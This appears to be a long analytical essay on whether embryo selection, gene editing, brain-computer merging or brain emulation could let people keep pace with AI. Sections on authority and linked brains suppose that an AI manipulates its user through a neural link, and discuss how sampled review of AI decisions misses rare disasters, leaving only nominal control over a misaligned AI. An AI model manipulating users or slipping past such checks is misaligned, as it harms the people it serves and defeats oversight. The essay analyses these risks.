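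Whether the combination works as the sum predicts is harder to say. Even among half a million volunteers, the highest score would normally be less than 5 SD above the average. Suppose each extra SD of score adds slightly less than the one before, so that

$$G(x) = 5x - cx^2,$$

where $x$ is the number of SDs. With $c = 0.1$, a person 2 SD above the average falls 0.4 points short of the simple prediction, which a large study could easily miss. At 10 SD the shortfall is 10 points, and the gain is 40. With $c = 0.25$ the shortfall at 2 SD is a full point, which a study of 250,000 people should detect, and the gain at 10 SD is only 25. So existing data make a gradual decline of that size unlikely. They can't exclude a cliff somewhere beyond 5 SD.

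Breeders have gone well past the natural range in other species. A selection experiment begun at the University of Illinois in 1896 raised the oil content of maize from about 5% to more than 20%. Modern broiler chickens weigh more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 strain raised on the same feed. These results are strong evidence that additive gains can continue a long way. But breeders worked one generation at a time and discarded the animals that did badly, and the chickens still developed leg and heart trouble. A laboratory that tried to raise intelligence by 10 standard deviations in one step would have no intermediate generations to learn from and could not discard the children who did badly.

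A gain of 50 points would also fall short of Benson-Tilsen's own target. It would take the child of average parents to an IQ of 150, which about 1 person in 2,300 reaches naturally. To produce someone at 7 SD, or 205, the same procedure would have to start from embryos with an expected IQ of 155. The projection is a reasonable estimate of what the statistics imply, but it doesn't justify promising parents anything. A smaller increase of 3 or 4 SD in the score would stay within the range already found in people. By the same arithmetic, it would add 15 to 20 points, and that estimate involves much less guesswork.

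### Changing an adult's brain

Editing adults' brain cells would help people who are already alive and could consent to it. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He expects each variant to have a much smaller effect in an adult than in an embryo, because some of the relevant genes are active only during development. An adult brain has also finished its early periods of rapid learning, and the edits would not reach many of its cells.

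No experiment, even in animals, supports the upper estimate for gene editing. The closest medical precedent is the 2025 treatment of a baby in Philadelphia, KJ Muldoon, with an editor custom-made to correct one mutation. The treatment targeted the liver, which readily absorbs the fatty particles that carry the editor. Raising intelligence would be much harder because it would take hundreds of edits, and the brain has a barrier that keeps most such particles out.

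Editing the brain's neurons would also produce far more errors. If each of 86 billion neurons received 200 edits and one edit in a thousand went wrong, the brain would contain about 17 billion faulty edits. Most might be harmless, since a neuron uses only part of its genome and hardly ever divides. But the supporting cells around neurons do divide, and a faulty edit in one could start a tumour.

Neural transplantation avoids editing existing cells, but a hundred million new neurons would add only about 0.12% to the brain's total. To matter, they would have to be unusually well placed or unusually good. Benson-Tilsen also concedes that long-distance communication within the brain may limit problem-solving more than the number of neurons does.

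Human neurons transplanted into an animal's brain can join a working circuit. Revah and colleagues (2022) put clumps of human cortical tissue into the brains of newborn rats. The tissue grew and responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, and stimulating it with light could influence the rats' behavior. Han and colleagues (2013) came closer to enhancement. They transplanted human glial progenitors, which develop into supporting cells, into newborn mice, and the mice later learned several tasks faster than mice given mouse cells. Both groups used newborn animals, whose brains were still forming connections. Human glial cells also might not improve learning in people, who already have them.

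Surgeons have also begun transplanting lab-grown cells into people with Parkinson's disease, and two small trials published in 2025 reported no serious harm from the cells. Those cells mainly have to release dopamine in the right region, whereas cells meant to improve reasoning would have to form useful connections, and nobody knows which ones to aim for.

### What do the law and the market allow?

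American parents can legally choose an embryo by its predicted IQ, since no federal law forbids it. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients avoid this restriction by asking their clinic for the embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for ranking.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, a clause in the annual US spending law has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start such a pregnancy. China made the practice a crime after the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls to resist HIV. A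 Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

Several start-ups are working on it anyway. Preventive, founded by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, announced nearly $30 million of funding in October 2025. Manhattan Genomics launched the same year under the entrepreneur Cathy Tie. Both say they want to prevent disease, and neither had announced a pregnancy when it launched. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, is more open about its interest in enhancement. In May 2025, three scientific societies for cell and gene therapy responded to the renewed interest by calling for a ten-year moratorium.

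Less money is aimed directly at intelligence. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, planned to give $2–4 million to projects on human self-enhancement and empowerment, with Benson-Tilsen among those recommending recipients. The disease companies may matter more, because a method that could safely correct ten variants for heart disease would solve many of the problems of correcting ten for intelligence. A country that had legalised the heart disease treatment would also find it hard to police its use for intelligence.

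### A patient who cannot consent

No child consents to its genome, so the lack of consent can't by itself rule out germline engineering. It matters because the parents would be accepting an unfamiliar risk for their child, in exchange for a benefit the child doesn't medically need. A parent who accepts an experimental edit to prevent a fatal disease has a much stronger justification.

Selection and editing also differ in whom they can harm. A child born from a selected embryo can hardly complain of the choice, because otherwise someone else would have been born. Editing can damage an embryo and so harm a child who might otherwise have been healthy. Selection adds fairly little risk for parents who are already having IVF, but those who have IVF only to select for a higher score also take on hormone treatment, egg collection and a somewhat greater chance of complications in pregnancy.

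He Jiankui's work shows the danger of hurrying. His edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects against HIV, and his own data suggested that different cells in the embryos carried different changes. The twins born from those embryos will live with the changes and may pass them on to their children.

Even careful developers would struggle to show that gene editing is safe. If the first 100 edited children were all healthy, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%, and some harms, such as diseases that start at age 50, would take decades to appear. Animal tests can reveal gross errors in development, but mouse studies can't show whether a person will develop schizophrenia. Researchers would want to follow the children for life, but the children could refuse once they were old enough to understand the request.

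Benson-Tilsen answers that the same methods could give a child a genome that favors exceptional health and sanity. They could plausibly lower the risk of several common diseases, and he may be right that this benefit would outweigh the danger once the technology is mature. The first children would get much less protection, because the danger to them comes mainly from editing errors and faulty epigenetic marks, which a polygenic score doesn't measure.

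## Could enhanced people keep pace with AI or merge with it?

A person with the best genome anyone could design would still think with ordinary neurons and take about twenty years to grow up. Several prominent technologists therefore want people to merge with AI instead of competing with it. They imagine a link between brain and computer so close that the two work as one mind.

Elon Musk says Neuralink's long-term purpose is to help people keep pace with AI by merging with it. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he points to gorillas and chimpanzees, which lost most of their habitat to humans, a more intelligent primate, and hopes for a "symbiosis" that stops anyone monopolising intelligence. His main worry is speed. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, a 2024 interview, he says a person would seem as slow as a tree to an AI communicating at terabits a second. He thought implants might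 reach a megabit a second in about five years. By September 2026, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he put peak human bandwidth at about 100 bits a second and argued that any faster channel would improve alignment between people and machines.

Musk's own figures weaken this argument. A megabit a second is 10,000 times faster than the peak he gives for humans, but still a million times slower than a terabit a second. If low speed makes a person seem like a tree, a person with the implant would still seem like one.

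In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman worries more about conflict. He expects two species to fight if both want to dominate the planet, so he would rather have everyone on one team, and he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". It could involve electrodes or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Without a merge, he guesses, humanity will start up digital intelligence and then fade away. As The Nation (2026) points out, this fits badly with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI, which he runs, wants to "augment and elevate people", not replace them.

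Altman also co-founded Merge Labs to pursue the idea. The company announced $252 million of funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that it wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the founders said they would start with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, and with proteins that make a neuron's activity easier for ultrasound to detect. A gene therapy would presumably have to deliver the proteins, and no gene therapy can yet reach enough of the brain.

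In *We have to Upgrade*, the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb (2023) argues for merging with AI because he sees no good outcome unless humans become superintelligent themselves, perhaps as a small emotional core inside a much larger mind. He thinks that AGI is inevitable, that people as they are would soon lose control of it, and that any alignment would be unstable. Even an obedient AI, he argues, would give awful people more power.

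Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, hopes that merging with AI will let people keep using it as a tool. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposes brain-computer interfaces that cut the time for an exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and take less mental effort to use. Uploading minds to computers might follow, CryptoSlate reports. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suspected that merging was a "vain hope".

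### Why the human share would shrink

In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Shulman (2023) replies to McCaleb that AI companies keep improving the machine half of any human-AI partnership, while the brain stays much the same. The person therefore contributes less and less, until the hybrid is basically an AI system. Shulman doubts that enhancement would let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months.

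A simple model shows why. Let $h$ be the useful work a brain does in a day, and suppose the machine attached to it starts at $m_0$ and doubles every $d$ months. After $t$ months the human share of the total is

$$\frac{h}{h + m_0\,2^{t/d}}.$$

If the person and the machine start out equal and the machine doubles every four months, the human share falls to 11% after one year and 1.5% after two. Enhancing the person helps little, because doubling $h$ delays the decline by only one doubling of the machine, which here is four months.

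The model assumes that machine work can substitute for human work. If some step still needs a person, extra machine work has to wait for that step, and enhancing the person who does it speeds up the whole process. Shulman's argument applies fully only once machines can do every kind of task, which is roughly what AGI means.

For years after computers overtook the best chess players in the late 1990s, a person working with a program could still beat the program alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Today a human partner adds little or nothing to the best programs. This intermediate period lasted much longer than Shulman's weeks or months, but human programmers were improving the software. Shulman has in mind AI systems that help to improve themselves, and nobody has yet seen how long a partnership with such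 systems lasts.

Shulman also rejects Musk's claim that a faster link would improve alignment. An AI that is trying to help will understand ordinary speech, and giving an untrustworthy AI access to anyone's brain makes little sense. Communication speed would matter mainly for a well-meaning AI that lacked enough instructions. But an advanced typist can produce 57,600 words in an eight-hour day, about the length of a short novel, and projects rarely go wrong because people lack time to type instructions. More often people don't know what they want or fail to foresee what a request will lead to, and an implant that transmitted their thoughts faster wouldn't fix that.

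Shulman concludes that enhancement has to be useful early, by helping people make better decisions about problems such as how to align the first AGI. The one other use he sees for neural interfaces is lie detection, which, if it worked, might let American and Chinese leaders verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AGI treaty.

### Would the silicon need the person?

Another objection is that any chip that could usefully extend a mind could also run without it. This builds on Bostrom's point that a chip able to do most of a brain's work would already be an AGI. If so, merging with AI requires building the kind of AI that merging was supposed to protect people from.

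How much force this has depends on what the silicon does. Imagine cutting the link and seeing what is left:

- A chip that only carries signals between two areas of the brain does nothing by itself.
- A memory store still holds its records, but it doesn't act on them.
- A system that takes a half-formed problem and returns a plan will do the same for anyone who sends it problems, including another program.

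Only the last of these adds much reasoning. The more thinking an extension does, the less it depends on its user, so the objection is weakest against devices that do little thinking, which wouldn't let anyone keep pace with AI.

A developer might try to tie the system to one brain by training it to read only that person's neural code. This would make the system harder to use without that person, but probably not for long, because the link would record both sides of every exchange. Someone could use those recordings to train another network to imitate the person's side.

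The hardware makes it even easier to separate the AI from the person. An implant can't safely warm the tissue around it by more than a degree or two, so it can draw only a tiny fraction of the power that a data-centre chip uses. The AI half of a merged mind would therefore run in a data centre, where its owner could also run it for other customers or with no person attached. Companies would have an obvious reason to run it without a person, because it would then require no surgery and wouldn't have to stop for anyone's sleep.

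### Authority without most of the thinking

A person who merged with an AI might still be in charge. Musk suggests that humans could be a "source of will" for AI. In his account, the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, the older brain structures involved in hunger, fear and desire, yet most of its effort goes into satisfying those drives. A powerful AI might serve a whole person in the same way.

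Neuroscientists consider this picture of the brain too simple, since the two parts constantly influence each other and neither simply controls the other. Even if it were accurate, the cortex and the limbic system share one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI in a data centre has no such tie to its user. People also find ways to resist their appetites fairly often, as a dieter does by not buying biscuits.

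Human institutions are a better model. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it, and a minister can run a department whose staff know far more about its work than the minister does. Both can say what they want, judge roughly whether they got it, and dismiss people who fail them. But they also rely on rival experts, auditors and journalists to expose bad advice, and their advisers are not vastly more intelligent than they are.

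A person can keep the final say over an AI's rare, important decisions without slowing the AI much. Suppose an AI makes each decision in 0.1 seconds, and its user needs 10 seconds to review one. If the user reviews every decision, the pair takes 101 times as long as the AI alone. If the user reviews one in a thousand, the average time per decision rises from 0.1 to 0.11 seconds, an increase of only 10%.

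It is hard to choose which decisions to review, because only the AI has access to them all. Random checks are good at finding common faults but often miss rare ones. If ten decisions in a million are disastrous, a random sample of one in a thousand has about a 1% chance of including any of them. So the user has to trust the AI to flag what matters, or use other trustworthy systems to check it.

A person could therefore keep real authority over an aligned AI while doing very little of the thinking. Their authority over a misaligned AI would be mostly nominal, and a faster link wouldn't change that. Greater intelligence might help more, since a smarter reviewer can follow harder arguments and notice more tricks, but only while the reviewer's ability is close to the machine's.

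### How quickly is AI improving?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

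METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates, including those of the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, are closer to four months. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%, or about a third of one doubling. The correction therefore shifts any projection by only a few weeks.

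Seven doublings would take the horizon from 16 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2030 |
| 28 months | 2042 |

The last row assumes that progress suddenly slows to a seventh of the recently estimated rate. Even then, a child conceived in 2027 would be under 15 when the horizon reached one working year.

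These projections are less certain than they look in the table. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the trend now extends beyond that range. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear answers. A model that can complete year-long tasks half the time would still fail at the rest, and a failure that takes a year to discover is a serious setback.

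There is also direct evidence against a rapid take-off. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index of many combined benchmarks had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a fast but steady pace. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan published the same month, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

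Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite. In September 2026 it reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure needs some caution, because people still supervised that work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. But a rise that large in six months is what we would expect if Shulman's argument is right.

### When would enhanced people be ready?

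A child conceived in 2027 would be about 22 in 2050, a normal age to begin research. A prodigy might start in 2046. Forecasts for AI range from long before those dates to slightly after them.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to take over an AI company's programming around 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a much later median year for AGI, 2050, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

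Part of this spread comes from different definitions. An automated coder might be useless at law or medicine, whereas the panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80% likely. On these figures, there is about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and so about a 60% chance that the child starts work first. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

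The table compares the methods with three of these forecasts. The starting dates for germline engineering and adult gene editing are invented, and optimistic given the state of the research.

| Method | Earliest useful date | Automated coder in 2028 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs and brain stimulation | Now, with small gains | In time | In time | In time |
| Adult gene editing, human trials from 2030 | About 2040 | Too late | Too late | In time |
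| Implant with a million connections | 2039 to 2046 at a chip-like pace, 2065 to 2096 at historical rates | Too late | Too late | Only at the faster pace |
| Embryo selection in 2027, a few IQ points | About 2050 | Too late | Too late | Barely |
| Germline engineering, first pregnancy in 2035 | About 2058 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

No method of strong enhancement would be ready before AGI under the two earlier forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2050, methods that work on adults have a chance, but a child ready in 2050 would have no time to do anything useful first. Germline engineering could help only if AGI arrives in the 2060s or later, or if AI development halts for a long time.

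People who favour merging don't expect it soon either. Observer reports that Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". McCaleb guessed in 2023 that upgrading people would take about 15 years and that humans had about six years of control left, so they would lose control around 2029 and the upgrades would arrive around 2038. One reader of his post, who had left a neuroscience doctorate because AI was moving faster than enhancement research, estimated that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. This reader thought the same effort would delay the loss of control more than it would speed up the biology. Another reader pointed out that even if researchers could already upgrade chimpanzees reliably, testing the method in people might take 15 years.

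AI could shorten the wait for enhancement, and both McCaleb and Merge Labs hope it will. A model that designs better gene editors or decodes neural signals more accurately would mostly help methods for enhancing adults, because it can't make children grow up faster. But an AI that compressed decades of neuroscience into a few years would probably be close to the systems that enhancement is meant to help people control. Shulman expects AGI to quickly develop better technologies than neural interfaces, but by then the first decisions about aligning it would already have been made.

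### What a linked brain exposes

If engineers did build such a link, it would give attackers a new route into a person's mind. *The Merge*, Vance's story in LIFE magazine, describes how Noland Arbaugh, the first Neuralink patient, controls his computer through a wireless connection. Wireless medical devices have had serious flaws before. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers, which someone nearby with the right equipment could have reprogrammed. The agency knew of no patient harmed by such an attack.

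An intruder who hacked an implant like Arbaugh's, which only reads brain activity, might steal messages or send false commands to his computer. If the device also writes to the brain, an intruder could affect the user directly. Deep brain stimulation can alter mood and sometimes make patients impulsive. No one can yet insert a chosen belief, but an attacker might sway a user's opinion of a proposal by making them slightly calmer whenever they read it. The user would probably take the feeling for their own.

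A linked AI could manipulate its user even if no intruder broke into the link. Altman admitted in 2017 that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms on his phone and social media steered him toward, and those algorithms could only observe his taps and scrolling. A linked AI could measure the brain's response to each message and adjust the next one within a fraction of a second. McCaleb and Musk want the link partly because they don't expect AI to be safe without it, so Shulman's warning about giving an untrusted AI read and write access applies to the whole merging proposal.

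Even an honest device can influence a decision. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that such interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Suppose a user's neural activity favours "no" over "yes" by 3 to 2, while the software, going by the user's past behaviour, expects "yes" by 3 to 1. The standard rule for combining the two gives

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \frac{3}{1} \times \frac{2}{3} = 2,$$

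so the device reports "yes". Speech implants already use language models in this way, but their users can see a wrong word and correct it. Someone whose AI had already acted on the answer might never notice, or might decide afterwards that "yes" was what they had meant. Better signals reduce the problem, since the software then has less to guess.

Precautions include making a device read-only, giving the user a physical off switch, and having independent engineers inspect the software. But a read-only device can't put new thoughts into the brain, and someone who has come to think with a device is less willing to switch it off. They might have built a career on abilities they would lose within seconds.

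The supplier would then have a great deal of power over its users. It could abandon them, as Second Sight did, or use a software update to change a model that was working perfectly. The update might make the model more cautious, more expensive or more favourable to the company's interests, and every user's judgement would shift at the same time. One of the founders of Merge Labs, an implant company, also runs the company that is supplying it with AI models.

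Users could switch suppliers if the devices followed a common standard, though replacing an implant is harder than changing a phone contract. Refusing an implant might also be hard. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. A lawyer whose competitors all had implants might accept one, on whatever terms it came with, to keep her clients.

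## Would a brain copied into a computer combine the advantages of both?

Whole brain emulation would go further than an implant by running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. Its supporters hope for a mind with a human character and the practical advantages of software. Its operators could run it faster than a living brain, copy it, pause it and read any part of its state. They also wouldn't have to wait twenty years for a child to grow up. A laboratory that ran a thousand copies of an experienced alignment researcher at ten times normal speed would get 10,000 researcher-years of work every year.

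Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) lay out the technical plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outward results, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it had no such memory.

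### Scan, interpret, simulate

The scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice under an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, so experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford settled on 50-nanometre slices, each imaged at a resolution of 5 nanometres. A brain 14 centimetres wide would make 2.8 million slices.

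Interpretation turns the images into a list of parts. Software lines up the slices, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, and estimates the type of each cell and the strength of each connection. People then correct the tracing errors.

A computer simulates the brain by updating all these parts from moment to moment. The simulated brain also needs a virtual or robotic body, because people deprived of sensation and movement start to show mental deficits within days. A convincing virtual world would add very little to the computing required.

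Copying a brain into a computer doesn't require understanding how it thinks, just as a clerk can copy a book in a language he can't read. But the copier has to know which physical details matter, as the clerk has to tell letters from stains. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible unless the brain has "scale separation", meaning there is a level of detail below which simple averages can replace the finer workings without changing what the brain does.

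The table gives their estimates for a human brain at five levels of detail. The chip counts are a separate calculation, based on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and have 288 gigabytes of memory, roughly like a leading AI chip of 2025.

| What the model tracks | Memory, terabytes | Operations a second | Chips needed | Forecast year for a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
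| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 170 | 2008 to 2023 |
| Each neuron's spikes and connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 28,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 10 million | 2033 to 2068 |
| The same, plus chemical concentrations | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 2044 to 2087 |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ | 2111 to 2201 |

Most of the workshop's participants expected the answer to be in the middle three rows. The earlier dates assume that the price of computing falls as quickly as it had for supercomputers, and one of those dates has already proved wrong. Frontier, the first officially ranked supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

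Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a tenfold error in these figures moves a date by only about five years. The main uncertainty is which row has the level of biological detail an emulation needs, a question Zanichelli and colleagues still list as unresolved. Tracking the electrical state of each part of a neuron takes 10,000 times as much computation as tracking only spikes and connections.

### How much of a brain has anyone mapped?

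A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Scientists published the first connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Scientists have now mapped the whole brains of a female and a male adult fruit fly, each with about 140,000 neurons.

Brain mapping is far less complete for mammals. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the whole. That volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain. People have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells.

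The cost of mapping a brain has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI has since made proofreading about as cheap as imaging for cubic-millimetre samples. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would drop below $1 billion.

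Recording a living brain is harder than scanning a dead one, which can sit in storage while technicians work through it. Nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm. For mammals, researchers will probably have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure, and they don't yet know how to do that.

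Four decades after the worm's first connectome, the best models reproduce only some of its behaviours, which suggests that a wiring diagram is far from enough to emulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on human brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it a few decades away. On that schedule, emulation would arrive after an AGI built in 2032, as would the methods of strong enhancement.

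### A fly brain, a worm brain and the same legs

In March 2026 a San Francisco start-up, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. The company claimed that a complete emulation of a fly's brain was controlling the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes something more limited. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. After 15 milliseconds of simulated activity, the software checks a few output neurons, including two that control steering, one that sets forward speed and one that triggers feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate the walk of real flies, then move the legs. The team set by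 hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The model also receives visual signals, but they influence behaviour so little that Eon calls them somewhat "decorative".

The connectome therefore helped determine when the fly turned or groomed, but not how it walked. Its role in triggering those actions is a real achievement, since in earlier research the same brain model had reproduced feeding and grooming circuits from little more than the wiring.

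Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly. A trained network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, concedes in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

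The worm experiment has its own gaps. In the published reviews of *The digital sphinx*, two reviewers noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful beat. Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would do as well, but they hadn't tried one. A reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way, which is a more worrying question for anyone hoping to emulate people.

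Conversation would be a poor test of a human emulation, because language models already talk like people without being copies of anyone. A better test would disturb the emulation in a new way, such as with a simulated drug, and compare its response with the original brain's. Researchers would have to collect all the comparison data before the scan, because the scan would kill the person.

### Why a wiring diagram can't learn

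Brains change as they work. A synapse that has just fired repeatedly may become weaker or stronger within tens of milliseconds. Longer-lasting changes take minutes to hours, and over longer periods neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Some signals also spread outside the wiring. Simulations suggest that dopamine released at one synapse can reach others 20 micrometres away, where it may affect learning.

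A scan shows the state of the synapses when the brain died, but not the rules by which experience would have changed them, and electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules involved. An emulation without those rules might resemble Henry Molaison, a patient who lost parts of both hippocampi to surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation and recall his youth, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. A copy in that condition could answer questions about old research but couldn't spend ten years on a new problem, as advocates of enhancement want it to.

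Slightly wrong rules might be worse than none. Suppose an error makes certain synapses lose 0.1% of their strength each day. Nobody would notice after a week, but after two years those synapses would have about 48% of their original strength, since $0.999^{730} \approx 0.48$. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would reach that point in under 18 hours.

Researchers have little data for catching such errors, because recordings of neural activity cover at most about a hundredth of an animal's life. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal emulation to have working plasticity, including the growth and loss of connections between neurons. None of the models they rated scored highly on every criterion.

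### What would make an emulation safer than an AI?

Nobody knows how to write down human values precisely enough to build them into an AI. A good enough brain scan would copy a person's values without anyone having to write them down. The developers could choose someone who had behaved decently for decades, and they would know roughly what that person wanted and feared.

They could also test the copy in ways that are impossible with a living person. Suppose they start 1,000 copies from the same saved state, offer each one a bribe in slightly different circumstances, and find that all of them refuse. The true acceptance rate in such situations is then probably below 0.3%. The copies can't learn from earlier tests, because each begins with the same memories. But they might guess they were being tested, and a bribe offered by a researcher isn't much like control of a government. The test would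 also reveal little about value drift after years of running.

Inspection has the limits it has with artificial networks. Engineers could read the strength of every synapse without knowing which ones held a grudge.

All of this assumes an accurate copy. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expects cruder techniques to produce a distorted, roughly human mind first. In 2008 he and Sandberg counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and expected researchers to find dozens more. These chemicals affect mood and learning, so a copy that handled one wrongly might keep its vocabulary and planning skills but lose its sympathy for other people. Its developers could easily miss the change, particularly if they were selling those skills.

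### The by-product may come first

Bostrom's main worry is that emulation research would produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. Such a system could have much of a brain's ability to learn without a chosen person's character. He and Sandberg saw this possibility in 2008, when they wrote that the cortex's circuits and learning rules might serve as a general learning system. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this risk can't be avoided, because AI developers could use the partial emulations that have to come before complete ones.

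Daniel Eth (2017), then at Yale, reports that Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch, partly because it would be messier than a designed system. That comparison no longer holds up well, because today's leading systems are also messy, even though they draw little on neuroscience.

The worry about speed has held up better. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while developers train leading language models on more than ten trillion. A company that discovered how the brain learns from so little data could build far more capable systems. Researchers need the same knowledge to build an emulation that can learn, so they can't finish a useful one without working out something AI developers want.

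Even a successful emulation might only postpone the danger. As *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* explains, Bostrom expects a second risky transition, from emulated brains to fully artificial minds that run more efficiently. Let $q$ be the probability that an emulation programme yields neuromorphic AI first, and $n$ the risk of catastrophe if it does. Let $e$ be the risk from the emulations themselves and $s$ the risk from the later transition. The programme lowers the total risk only if

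$$q\,n + (1-q)\,[\,e + (1-e)\,s\,] < d,$$

where $d$ is the risk from ordinary AI development without the programme. Take the invented values $n$ = 30%, $e$ = 5%, $s$ = 10% and $d$ = 20%. The programme is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first is below about 35%. These numbers are generous to emulation, since they assume that emulated researchers would halve the risk from artificial minds. If they reduced it only to 16%, $e$ and $s$ alone would bring the total to just over 20%, and the programme would make things worse even with no chance of a by-product.

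### One worker, many copies

Copying an 8,000-terabyte emulation over a link that carries one terabyte a second would take a little over two hours. The economist Robin Hanson explains the consequences for wages in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Once computers are plentiful, competition pushes the wage for a job down to roughly

$$w = r + \frac{T}{n} + x,$$

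where $r$ is the cost of running one copy, $T$ the cost of training the original, $n$ the number of trained copies, and $x$ whatever it takes to get at least two emulations to compete for the job. Training a surgeon for $500,000 costs only $5 per worker if she then makes 100,000 copies of herself.

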